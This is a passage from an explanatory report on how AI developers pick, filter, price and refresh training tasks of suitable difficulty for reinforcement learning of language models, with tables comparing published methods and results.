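4. For each category in the batch, compute the payoff r, the average absolute advantage of its rollouts.
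5. Set the new Q to αr + (1 − α)Q, where α is between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

Chen and colleagues call step 5 a TD(0) update, after a standard reinforcement learning method. Here the update is a moving average that gives recent payoffs more weight.

With pass/fail scores, GRPO and large groups, a problem's payoff is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass rate. The payoff peaks at a 50% pass rate, consistent with the variance argument in the previous section. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy, 50% of medium and 5% of hard problems, with similar pass rates within each category. The payoffs are then 0.60, 1.00 and 0.44. With τ = 0.5, once its estimates have settled, the algorithm draws 25% easy, 56% medium and 18% hard problems. If the pass rates rise to 99%, 85% and 30%, the shares shift to 13%, 35% and 52% without a preset schedule.

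The algorithm averages payoffs over individual problems, which avoids relying on a category's overall pass rate. If the model always solves half the problems in a category and never solves the other half, the overall pass rate is 50%, but the average payoff is zero.

Chen and colleagues compared SEC with random selection of problems in puzzles and mathematics. For the puzzles in the table, the test problems were harder than any in training. Zebra puzzles require working out who owns what from a list of clues, and ARC-1D puzzles require inferring a rule from examples.

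| Test | 3B model, random | 3B model, SEC | 7B model, random | 7B model, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra puzzles | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| MATH-500 | 66.8% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

SEC helped the smaller model on all five tests but the larger one on only two. The gains on AIME amount to about one problem out of 30. All the scores come from each run's highest-scoring saved checkpoint, so they don't show how well the models did at the end of training.

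SEC's advantage was clearer when the training set mixed three kinds of puzzle. Accuracy on the harder Countdown problems collapsed partway through the randomly mixed run. SEC remained stable, using nine arms, one for each combination of puzzle and difficulty. It may therefore be more useful for balancing different kinds of task than for choosing among difficulty levels of one task.

Other groups' tests of SEC are less favourable. When Parashar and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SEC, it did worse than with the random mix on hard Blocksworld problems (scoring 13.8%), about the same on Countdown, and 2.3 points better on MATH. They also report that SEC needed careful tuning for each model and dataset. *Actor-Curator* (2026), which trains a separate selector to pick problems expected to improve the model, reports higher peak scores than both SEC and uniform sampling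 on most benchmarks. That comparison covers only the first 100 steps of training with 3-billion-parameter models, so it mainly measures early progress.

### Creating new problems at the frontier

All these methods choose from a fixed pool, which eventually runs out of useful problems. Faro and colleagues instead use programs that can generate unlimited problems of a given type. Each program has settings that affect difficulty, such as the number of dice in a probability question. Faro and colleagues call each combination of settings a level.

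Frontier Learning starts with levels spread across the whole range and stores them in a buffer. At each step, it favours levels with a high average score on the measure from the previous section, which rewards rare successes, and adds a bonus for levels it hasn't used recently. It replaces some of the chosen levels with random new ones and "mutates" others by changing one setting slightly, most often at levels where the model succeeds between 5% and 95% of the time. The program then generates fresh problems for the GRPO update, and the results update the scores. When the buffer is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest priority.

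Faro and colleagues compared this with several baselines, running each method four times and testing on levels they had kept out of training. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four of the tasks below, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on Largest Island, where the goal is to find the largest connected region in a grid.

| Task | Training steps | Uniform draw from fixed levels | Best baseline | Frontier Learning |
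|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 200 | 44.2% | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 200 | 39.5% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 200 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Dice probabilities | 500 | 31.9% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Largest Island | 500 | 45.3% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

The gains over 200 steps are moderate, and they don't always come from hard problems. In Sokoban, the largest gain was on easier levels the model hadn't yet mastered. In decimal arithmetic, the gains were on easy and medium levels, and all methods were effectively tied on hard ones. A method can therefore raise the average score without helping the model solve harder problems.

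Over 500 steps, however, Frontier Learning kept improving on dice problems, while the baselines levelled off after 100 to 200 steps. It reached 72.6% on hard levels and 20.7% on extra-hard ones, where the standard baselines stayed below 5.5%.

Better selection from the existing levels explains little of this. On the dice task, SEC scored 33.3%, and a method that used the Frontier Learning score on a fixed set of levels scored 31.2%, both close to the uniform draw. Adding random new levels raised the second method's score only to 33.5%, while adding mutation raised it to 62.5%. Mutation without the scoring rule reached 47.1%, with wide variation between runs. Small changes to levels the model can partly solve may supply the intermediate steps that a fixed set lacks. That would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that learning stalls when the gaps between levels are too large.

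The comparison may be unfair to SEC. Faro and colleagues scale advantages in a way that gives every mixed group equal weight. If they calculated SEC's payoff from those advantages, the payoff could distinguish mixed groups from uniform ones but could not favour a 50% pass rate.

### Keeping difficulty estimates current

Reusing old rollouts avoids generating new ones, but the estimates go out of date. Zhou and colleagues measured the error while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, using the current model's failure rate over eight rollouts as the reference. That reference is itself imprecise, since two independent measurements differed by about 0.17 on average. Existing estimators missed it by more than 0.25, or about two rollouts in eight, and their errors grew after roughly 40 training steps.

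Their own method, DARE, stores past rollouts and reweights them to match the current model. Each one gets a weight w equal to the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the older model would have. The method caps extreme weights and estimates

failure rate = sum of w over failed rollouts ÷ sum of w over all rollouts

Suppose two of eight stored rollouts succeeded, and the current model is three times as likely as the old one to generate those two but equally likely to generate the six failures. The estimated failure rate is then 6 ÷ (6 + 2 × 3), or 50%, instead of the outdated 75%.

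This gave the most accurate difficulty estimates in their comparison, but the final model reached the same accuracy, 69.8%, as with the much cruder method of asking the model itself to judge difficulty. As the previous section noted, selection alone barely beat random drawing.

The full version of DARE, which also changes how the model trains on each problem, reached 72.6%. Easy problems get four rollouts and a small penalty for long answers, while hard ones get 16 rollouts, some of which include an earlier successful solution as a hint. Accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from 45.5% with plain GRPO to 53.6%, while on the easiest it fell by about one point. The extra gain over selection alone must therefore come largely from these training changes.

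DARE is also supposed to keep easy and hard problems in the mix to limit forgetting. But at the published setting, its sampling formula makes a problem with an estimated 25% failure rate nearly two million times less likely to be drawn than one at 50%. Unless the code differs from the formula, the run would rarely use easy or hard problems while enough medium ones were available.

Another option is to predict difficulty before any model attempts the task. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. They fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which an agent's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. They then tried to predict the difficulties from task descriptions and from how uncertain small language models were about each next token in a reasoning trace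 about the task.

Krsteski and Meyer's predictions of task difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.40 with fitted difficulty when the predictor's training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 on unseen benchmarks. Task length alone had a correlation of about 0.1. In their example, estimating the difficulty of 100 tasks takes 100 million tokens with ten attempts at each task, and 4 million with their method. Predictions this weakly correlated with difficulty could help sort a pool of tasks that take many tokens to attempt, but could not reliably pick out those with a 50% pass rate. The method gives each task one difficulty for all agents, so the estimate doesn't change as a model improves. Krsteski and Meyer did not test whether their predictions improve reinforcement learning.

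### Gains per step and gains per unit of compute

The methods differ mainly in when they pay for information about difficulty.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra rollouts to measure difficulty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time filter | Attempts before training | Several per problem, once | Estimates go out of date |
| Dynamic sampling | Current rollouts | All those in discarded groups | High cost when few groups are mixed |
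| Easy-to-hard schedule | Labels or attempts before training | None during the run | Doesn't respond to the model's progress |
| SEC | Recent rollouts, by category | None | Needs meaningful categories |
| Frontier Learning | Recent rollouts, by level | None | Needs a problem generator |
| DARE | Stored rollouts, reweighted | A small sample at the start | Needs past rollouts on each problem |
| Prediction | Task text and small models | None for new tasks | Weak correlation with difficulty |

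A graph of accuracy against training steps makes dynamic sampling look better than it is, because one step can involve many more rollouts than a step of plain GRPO. Bay and Yearick calculated a 44% share of uniform groups for Big-Math, and at that share a run would have to generate about 1.8 rollouts for each one it used.

Yu and colleagues report that the extra sampling barely affected total training time. Each step in their system waits for the longest answers to finish, so the hardware can generate extra rollouts in the meantime. Those rollouts still use computation, and the argument is weaker for systems that already keep their hardware busy. Bae and colleagues found that filtered runs overtook the best plain GRPO result in fewer steps and less time. But their narrowest range, 40–60%, needed so many rollouts to fill each batch that training took longer overall.

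Faro and colleagues made a stricter comparison on the dice task by giving dynamic sampling the same total number of rollouts as the other methods. Dynamic sampling scored 25.4%, compared with 31.9% for the uniform draw. The results varied widely between runs, so they don't prove that dynamic sampling is worse, but they give no evidence that it saves compute.

### Beyond small models and puzzles

These findings may not extend to larger models. Apart from the 32-billion-parameter model trained with dynamic sampling, the models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters. SEC helped a 7-billion-parameter model less than a 3-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the stronger model could already learn from more of the pool. Most of the tasks were mathematics problems or puzzles, and the difficulty of puzzles is unusually easy to control. A developer can make a Countdown puzzle harder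 by adding a number, but most real software projects have no equivalent setting.

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) creates such a setting by inserting bugs into working machine-learning projects. An AI agent adds the bugs, and automated checks confirm that they make the program crash or perform worse. More changes make a harder task. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model first on examples of successful repairs and then with GRPO. One version trained only on easy tasks, one only on hard tasks, and one on easy, medium and hard tasks in that order. They tested each version on 22 projects outside the training data.

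| Training | Solved with 1 bug | Solved with 5 bugs | Solved with 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-range repair examples, no GRPO | 11 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Easy tasks only | 11 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Hard tasks only | 5 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All difficulties | 16 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

Training only on easy tasks did not prepare the model for harder ones. A model trained only on hard tasks was worse at finishing simple repairs than one trained on examples alone, even though it fixed more of the individual bugs in the one-bug tasks. Both results are evidence against always choosing tasks from one end of the difficulty range.

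On projects with 10 bugs, the model trained on the full range of difficulty solved four and the model trained only on hard problems solved two, a difference that could easily be chance. The full-range model also did better on other measures. With 10 bugs, it recovered an average of 81% of the projects' original performance, compared with 60% for the hard-only model. On SWE-bench Lite, a separate set of 300 software issues, the full-range model solved 33%, the hard-only model 22%, and a model trained only on easy problems 17%.

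The full-range model also learned from more example repairs, about 3,100 compared with 936 for the easy-only version and 628 for the hard-only version, so difficulty wasn't the only difference. The experiment supports including a wide range of difficulty in software training, but it doesn't show that the easy-to-hard order helped, because no version trained on the full range in random order.

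## How do AI developers build and filter their pools of problems?

Developers collect far more problems than they train on. They discard problems that are broken, have easily guessed answers, or are much too easy or hard for the model. In published cases, between about one in thirty and three-quarters of the candidates remained. Most of the rules remove the easiest and hardest problems instead of aiming for a 50% pass rate, and the cutoffs vary. Several companies describe their rules in technical reports. Information about the largest closed labs comes from interviews and is less precise.

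### What people in the industry report

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These standards differ, since one success in 64 is 1.6% and one in 128 is 0.8%. A single success is also weak evidence of a task's true pass rate. In 64 rollouts, a task with a true pass rate of 2% has about a 27% chance of producing no successes, and a task with a true pass rate of 0.5% has about the same chance of producing at least one.

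The minimum pass rate seems partly meant to show that a task is possible. One founder of a company that builds environments didn't want tasks with a 0% pass rate, because they might be impossible, unless a second person had solved them without seeing the answer. A minimum of 2% makes sense only with large groups of rollouts, because eight rollouts on such a task seldom include a success.

At the other end, one interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. By then the model has less left to gain from the task, so the compute may do more good on a harder one. This is a better explanation for the threshold than a loss of training signal, because the variance of the scores at 70% is the same as at 30%, and 84% of its maximum. An interviewee also recommended starting with a mixture of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting the model to begin solving the 0% tasks during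 the run. A researcher at one of the newer labs wanted a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, and another wanted tasks that build on common skills. Both preferences fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that learning stalls when the gaps between difficulty levels are too large.

Demand for different kinds of task is shifting too. Mathematics and coding tasks are still the most plentiful, though one interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking. A founder said mathematics tasks are easy to make, but training on them carries over less well to other abilities. Coding tasks are moving from isolated bug fixes towards whole working setups, with an issue tracker and a code editor. One founder expected office tasks to keep growing because the work is valuable and its results are easy to measure.

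These are informal estimates. Barber and Denain spoke with nine of the 18 people and got written answers from the other nine, and some of the 18 sell tasks. The article ties none of the pass-rate figures to a named lab, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind follows them. It does cite a September 2025 report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic has also advertised jobs for people to build environments. It works with Benchling, a biology software company, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create tasks, but they don't know the details. Even the sellers often can't tell whether a customer uses their tasks for reinforcement learning or to produce example solutions for the model to imitate.

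### Reflection's pool of nearly a million tasks

The AI company Reflection gives a much fuller account in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a 501-billion-parameter model built mainly for coding, reasoning and tool use. Reflection gathered several million checkable tasks from open collections, vendors and its own generation pipelines, and cut them to nearly one million for the final training run. It first set standards for quality and difficulty, then looked for as many varied tasks as possible that met them.

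Reflection defines a task's quality as having "zero noise" in its rewards. The instructions must be complete and sound, the verifier must give the same score to the same answer every time, and only a real solution may earn the reward. For command-line tasks, for example, a script containing the reference solution had to get full marks in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to get zero in all five.

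Difficulty is measured relative to the model being trained. A task is too hard if all or most rollouts in a group score zero, and too easy if all or most get full marks. Reflection adds that a task can seem easy because the question gives away the answer, or hard because it depends on a website that the model's search tool can't reach or sets a time limit that a correct program can't meet. Pass rates alone can't distinguish these flawed tasks from ones that are really easy or hard.

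Guessable questions are a related problem, because lucky guesses can give them a medium pass rate. Reflection worries that such questions teach the model to guess instead of working through a derivation. From its mathematics and science tasks it therefore removed

- yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and those whose wording supplies a short list of candidates;
- questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix;
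- questions whose answer is very common across the pool, such as 0, 1 or π;
- questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition or formula.

It also dropped questions that the starting model often solved with a low thinking budget, which allowed only a short chain of reasoning. Unlike an ordinary pass-rate filter, this test can keep questions that the model solves reliably but only after long reasoning. For web-search tasks, the equivalent check was whether a model could answer without searching, which would mean the question tested memory.

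Reflection used a different rule to judge the difficulty of web-search questions. It had a strong and a weak model attempt each question, and kept those where the strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher or the weak model never succeeded. This was meant to ensure that every question gave a useful reward signal. When a weak model beats a strong one, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong.

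The rule is probably better at removing questions with bad reference answers than at finding questions of medium difficulty. It keeps a question that the strong model solves 95% of the time and the weak one 80% of the time, but drops one with rates of 50% and 40%. If the model in training performs like the strong one, it will learn much less from the first question than from the second. The rule also keeps questions that neither model can solve, unless another filter catches them, because it makes an exception for questions the weak model never solves.

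Near-copies make a pool look larger than it is, and copies of test questions inflate benchmark results. To find them, Reflection broke each task's text into every run of seven consecutive characters and compared the resulting sets:

similarity = runs that both tasks contain ÷ runs that at least one contains

Two training tasks counted as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.95. For a training task and an evaluation task, the threshold was 0.80, which catches looser matches. The method misses paraphrases and translations, since these can share few runs of characters with the original.

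Open collections of tasks were useful early on, but they needed heavy filtering for a model as strong as Beam, and Reflection rejected the open terminal tasks altogether as not good enough. Vendors' tasks were good and hard, but expensive. Of the three sources, Reflection found that its own pipelines could best combine quality, difficulty and volume, though they also produced many tasks that had to be discarded. For office work, such as reports and spreadsheets, an independent panel of model votes kept only about 42% of the synthetic tasks that had already passed the pipeline's own checks. Between training experiments, Reflection studied the rollouts and removed tasks with newly discovered faults, so the pool shrank over time.

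### Difficulty rules at other developers

Many developers select problems by pass rate. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained to search and use tools, describes it as common practice to build a varied set of tasks, measure the model's pass rate on each, and drop those that are trivial or intractable. Developers differ on whether to drop both the easiest and the hardest problems, which model's pass rate to use, and whether to measure it again.

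Before reinforcement learning begins, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) drops only the tasks that the model already solves every time. It samples the rest to a target bell curve of pass rates, whose centre moves from easy tasks to hard ones during the run. Each domain's share of a batch stays fixed, so moving to harder tasks doesn't increase the share of, say, mathematics. When progress levels off, Nvidia measures the pass rate on every task again with the best version of the model so far and builds a new schedule. Unlike a fully preset schedule, this one can adjust to the model's progress. Nvidia compared the method with random sampling at the same domain shares and reports that it gave stable learning across domains.

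For Composer 2, Cursor used a cruder measure of difficulty, based on signs such as how many turns the model took and how many thinking tokens it used. Late in training, Cursor used this measure to draw harder tasks more often. It never trained on the same prompt twice, so it had no use for a method like DARE, which estimates a task's current difficulty from stored rollouts on that task. Effort is an imperfect substitute for a pass rate, because a task may take many turns when the codebase is large, and a rollout's length doesn't show whether the model ever succeeds.

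Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version of the model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder tasks during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. This resembles Frontier Learning, which mutates puzzle settings, but it uses real codebases.

Other developers filter the pool once, before training, and some remove most of it. *Let It Flow* (2025), on a software agent called ROME, describes reducing about 60,000 candidate tasks to about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. The developers estimated pass rates with several strong open models as well as their own. They also removed tasks whose tests didn't match their descriptions and tasks with unstable environments, such as those that rely on an outside service that may block the agent. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) started with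 an open pool of 14,399 terminal environments. Model judges first removed the faulty ones, and the researchers then dropped those that a capable reference agent couldn't solve, which left about 3,500.

Attempts at web research take a lot of compute, so *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) uses another shortcut. It has a strong chat model answer each web question 32 times from memory and keeps the questions that the model gets right less than 30% of the time. The rule sets no minimum success rate, because a question that the model always fails from memory may be easy for a model that can search. The rule removes questions that don't need searching, but it can't detect questions that are impossible even with a search tool. For other questions, the developers use the model they are about to train, and save compute by stopping as soon as the outcome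 is clear. For example, if the rule requires at least one success, they can stop after the first.

*Vela* (2026), which trains a model to predict what social media users will do, applies a difficulty filter to supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example solutions. The filter keeps tasks on which the model's average score over four answers, before fine-tuning, is between 0.2 and 0.8. Imitation doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so a task with uniform scores can still teach the model something, and the usual argument for such a range doesn't apply. The filter may still save effort by removing tasks the model has mastered.

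Developers seldom publish tests of their difficulty thresholds, but *QUBRIC* (2026) includes one. The project trained a 32-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, and a judge model scored the responses against a list of criteria. By default, it kept requests with starting pass rates of 20–50%, partly because that range contained enough requests to fill the training budget.

| Pass rates kept | Training examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (law) |
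|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The default did best on two tests and worst on the third. The hardest range did poorly on creative writing, but it also had less than half as many examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and quantity. Developers face the same trade-off, since a narrower range leaves fewer tasks. The two larger sets are a fairer comparison, but the differences between them are small, and neither is better on every test.

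The next table puts the published rules side by side.

| Source | Kind of task | Who attempts the tasks | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Several domains | The model itself, before the run and at plateaus | Drop 100%; move from high to low pass rates |
| Cursor (Composer 2) | Software | The model itself | Late in the run, favour tasks that take more turns and thinking |
| *Let It Flow* | Software | Several open models and its own | Keep moderate pass rates |
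| *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* | Terminal | A capable reference agent | Drop tasks it can't solve |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Web search | A strong and a weak model | Keep gaps of at least 12.5 points, or a weak score of zero |
| *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* | Web search | A strong chat model without search | Keep below 30% in 32 answers |
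| *QUBRIC* | Open-ended requests | The model itself, before the run | Keep 20–50% |
| *Vela* | User behaviour (fine-tuning) | The model itself, four answers | Keep average scores of 0.2–0.8 |

The thresholds aren't directly comparable, because a task's pass rate depends on whether the attempts come from the model in training, a stronger model, or a model without tools. This may explain much of the apparent disagreement. A more basic difference is whether developers keep tasks with no successful attempts. Nvidia's filter keeps them, which makes sense for a long run with repeated measurement, since the model may learn to solve them later. A developer who filters once and trains briefly has more reason to remove them.

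### What a task costs

Interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. Complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Environments are a separate expense. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product such as Slack. Spreading the cost of that replica over 300 tasks would add $1,000 to each. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use. Interviewees said it was easier to find experts to write the tasks than to manage them and check their work, which includes making sure they aren't having a language model do it.

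At those prices, a pool the size of Beam's would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, which helps explain why Reflection didn't rely on vendors alone.

Whether a $2,000 task is expensive depends on how much compute the developer spends training on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that the compute costs more than most people realise, so saving money on the task is a false economy. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks and would benefit if labs agreed. Their estimate is

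500,000 tokens per rollout × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run

They then assume that a lab uses each task five times across research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400. Barber and Denain quote that total in their article as Mechanize's estimate, not as a figure their interviewees confirmed.

Each input is open to question. The $15 was the public price of output from xAI's model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the value of the compute, since the lab could have sold the same capacity to customers. That holds only if customers would have bought it at that price. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, based on an average of about 100,000 at the time and fivefold annual growth. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek's R1 run, but DeepSeek's own report gives 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero. The result changes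 a great deal with the last two inputs:

| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts per task | One run | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 | 16 | $120 | $600 |
| 100,000 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| 100,000 | 16 | $24 | $120 |

In the first case, compute costs more than almost any task on the market. In the last, a $2,000 task costs about 17 times as much as the compute spent on it.

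Beam's figures allow a rough check against a real run. Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, the chips that run the model. With nearly a million tasks, that is about 100 rollouts per task, more than Erdil and colleagues assumed. If all the chips ran throughout, each task used about seven GPU-hours on average. At $480 per task, each GPU-hour would cost about $68, far more than cloud companies normally charge to rent such a chip. But the average includes many short mathematics questions, and a long software task would use much more GPU time than the average.

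Erdil and colleagues also need to link the cost of compute to the right price for a task. They reason that data and compute complement each other, so skimping on one wastes the other, and they compare using a cheap task on expensive compute to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. This shows that a bad task wastes money on compute even when the task itself is free. It doesn't show that labs should spend similar amounts on tasks and compute, and labs don't appear to do so. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. They conclude that spending on compute will far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

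Some evidence suggests that carefully made tasks work. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model on five sets of expert-built tasks, one set at a time, and discarded every group whose rollouts all earned the same reward. Scores rose on all 12 of their main benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points, although the gain on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, could be chance. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks, the model's score rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and four of the benchmarks. They compared each trained model only with the untrained one, so the experiment can't show whether cheaper tasks would have worked as well.

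In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year labs would favour a smaller number of expensive, hand-crafted tasks over automatically generated ones. The prices in the interviews are consistent with part of that prediction. But Cursor has since trained on far more generated tasks than before, and Reflection found that its own pipelines could meet its needs for quality, difficulty and scale. Generating tasks and filtering them strictly can evidently help supply a large training run, at least where a program or a model can do most of the checking.

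## Which problems remain useful as the model improves?

A problem is useful while the model solves it sometimes but not reliably, and in a long training run that stage can pass quickly. Developers replace mastered problems by rewriting them, searching for situations the model hasn't practised, or having a model write new ones. The model can also learn from problems it has never solved if developers supply hints, give partial credit or allow many more attempts.

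### How far the frontier moved in one run

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how quickly a pool of training problems can become too easy. Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive-programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end, although the median problem was roughly as hard as a "hard" problem on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. If Beam had trained on this pool alone, most rollouts late in training would have gone to problems it could already solve reliably.

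Reflection generated some of the web-search questions by starting from an answer with its own Wikipedia page and adding linked clues until only that answer fitted. These questions were also useful early in development, but most were too easy by the end of training.

Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times and added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through the run. On the software benchmark DeepSWE, the model solved 35% of tasks at the 79% mark and 41% at the end. The harder tasks may have caused some of that gain, but the model also trained for another fifth of the run between the two measurements, and benchmark scores had been rising steadily before the harder set was added. Reflection also added web-search tasks for the first time at the 83% mark. Isolating the effect of the harder tasks would take a second run that continued from that point without them.

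### Saturation outside training

Test problems also become less useful as models improve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The 97.6% score, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, is for a revised version of the tier, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

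OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. That access doesn't seem to explain the rise in scores, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had.

A saturated benchmark gives outsiders evidence that the strongest models have mastered problems of that difficulty, even though the benchmark is not training data. If a developer trained such a model on similar problems, nearly every group of rollouts would be entirely correct. Epoch AI has moved on to unsolved problems. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each has a formal statement in the proof checker Lean, which can check a proof even though no one knew the answer in advance.

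### Rewriting tasks towards a target pass rate

A developer can refresh a pool by editing the tasks already in it. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for terminal tasks, in which a model works by typing commands. The method estimates each task's pass rate from the current model's rollouts. An algorithm then chooses whether a language model should make the task harder, make it easier, or change it at about the same difficulty. The rewrite can deepen the existing task or produce a related one.

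The method assumes that a deeper, harder version lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points and that a harder version with more breadth lowers it by about 16. Easier versions raise it by the same amounts. Each option gets a score that peaks at a predicted pass rate of 50%:

score = exp(−(predicted pass rate − 0.5)² ÷ 0.08)

For a task the model solves 90% of the time, a deeper and harder version has a predicted pass rate of 65% and scores 0.75. A different task of the same difficulty scores 0.14. For a task the model never solves, the best option is an easier version with a predicted pass rate of 25%, which scores 0.46.

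The language model rewrites the instructions, files, tests, reference solution and software environment together. Wu and colleagues add the task to the training pool only if the reference solution passes the new tests. This shows that the tests can be passed, but not that they reject bad solutions. Reflection's check on terminal tasks also required that a do-nothing script fail. Wu and colleagues' check doesn't measure the new difficulty either. The 25-point shift is a fixed assumption, so a task meant to have a 50% pass rate could have a very different one.

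The experiment compared this method with three fixed recipes for generating tasks. Each produced 100 tasks for training the same 35-billion-parameter model.

| Source of training tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Few-shot (imitate examples) | 43.2% | 24.1% |
| Self-Instruct (invent related tasks) | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Evol-Instruct (evolve tasks in depth and breadth) | 46.8% | 25.6% |
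| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% |

Every set of new tasks helped, and the best fixed recipe accounted for roughly two-thirds or more of the gain on each terminal benchmark. Aiming for a 50% pass rate added another 2.4 and 2.1 points on these benchmarks, an encouraging but small improvement.

### Searching for cases the model hasn't practised

A customer-service environment can contain many more situations than its list of tools suggests. Whether an airline's system should allow a cancellation, for example, depends on the cabin class, the time since booking and the insurance. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) built GRADUS to search such an environment for combinations that existing tasks miss. It works as follows:

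1. A language model reads the environment's policies, code and data formats, and lists each action with its conditions and outcomes.
2. A ledger records which policy outcomes the tasks already cover, and the generator aims for the gaps.
3. The generator makes tasks harder by linking actions, adding separate requests or repeating an action. A booking change might alter whether the customer can later cancel.
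4. It then varies how the simulated customer asks, for instance by making the request ambiguous or adding pressure.

Tasks get harder with more rounds of step 3, as intended. A small model's success rate fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 17% on those that had gone through the most rounds.

Each new task comes with a reference sequence of actions. A solving agent attempts the task with a simulated customer, without seeing the reference. Code then replays both sequences from the same starting state and accepts the task only if the results match and the policy checks pass. If the results don't match, a language model diagnoses whether the task or the attempted solution is at fault, and the system repairs that part and tries again.

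The repair step matters because a pipeline that keeps only the tasks its model solves right away will favour easy ones. Of the tasks GRADUS accepted in the first round, 41% were medium-hard or hard. That share was 75% among the tasks it recovered in the second round and 83% among those it recovered in the third.

Ping and colleagues also used the system to write tests for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that had generated the tasks. Opus's success rate fell from 88% to 52% on airline tasks, from 89% to 60% on retail and from 85% to 43% on an in-car assistant. Part of that fall is due to selection, because they kept only tasks on which Opus reached the right result in at most five of eight attempts. GPT-5.2 provides a fairer comparison because it played no part in the selection. Its success rate fell from 82% to 64% on airline tasks, from 88% to 62% on retail and from 79% to 44% on the in-car assistant.

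Some faulty tasks passed the replay check. Two human annotators reviewed the test tasks and judged 87.5% of the airline tasks, all the retail tasks and 90.5% of the car tasks correct. Ping and colleagues computed the scores only on tasks that both annotators had accepted, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain why the scores fell.

GRADUS tasks also worked as training data. An 8-billion-parameter model that imitated solutions to them averaged 76% across the two benchmarks, compared with 59% for the best alternative that used the same task-writing model and the same amount of data. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 80% after imitation, and reinforcement learning raised that to 86%.

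### Models that set their own problems

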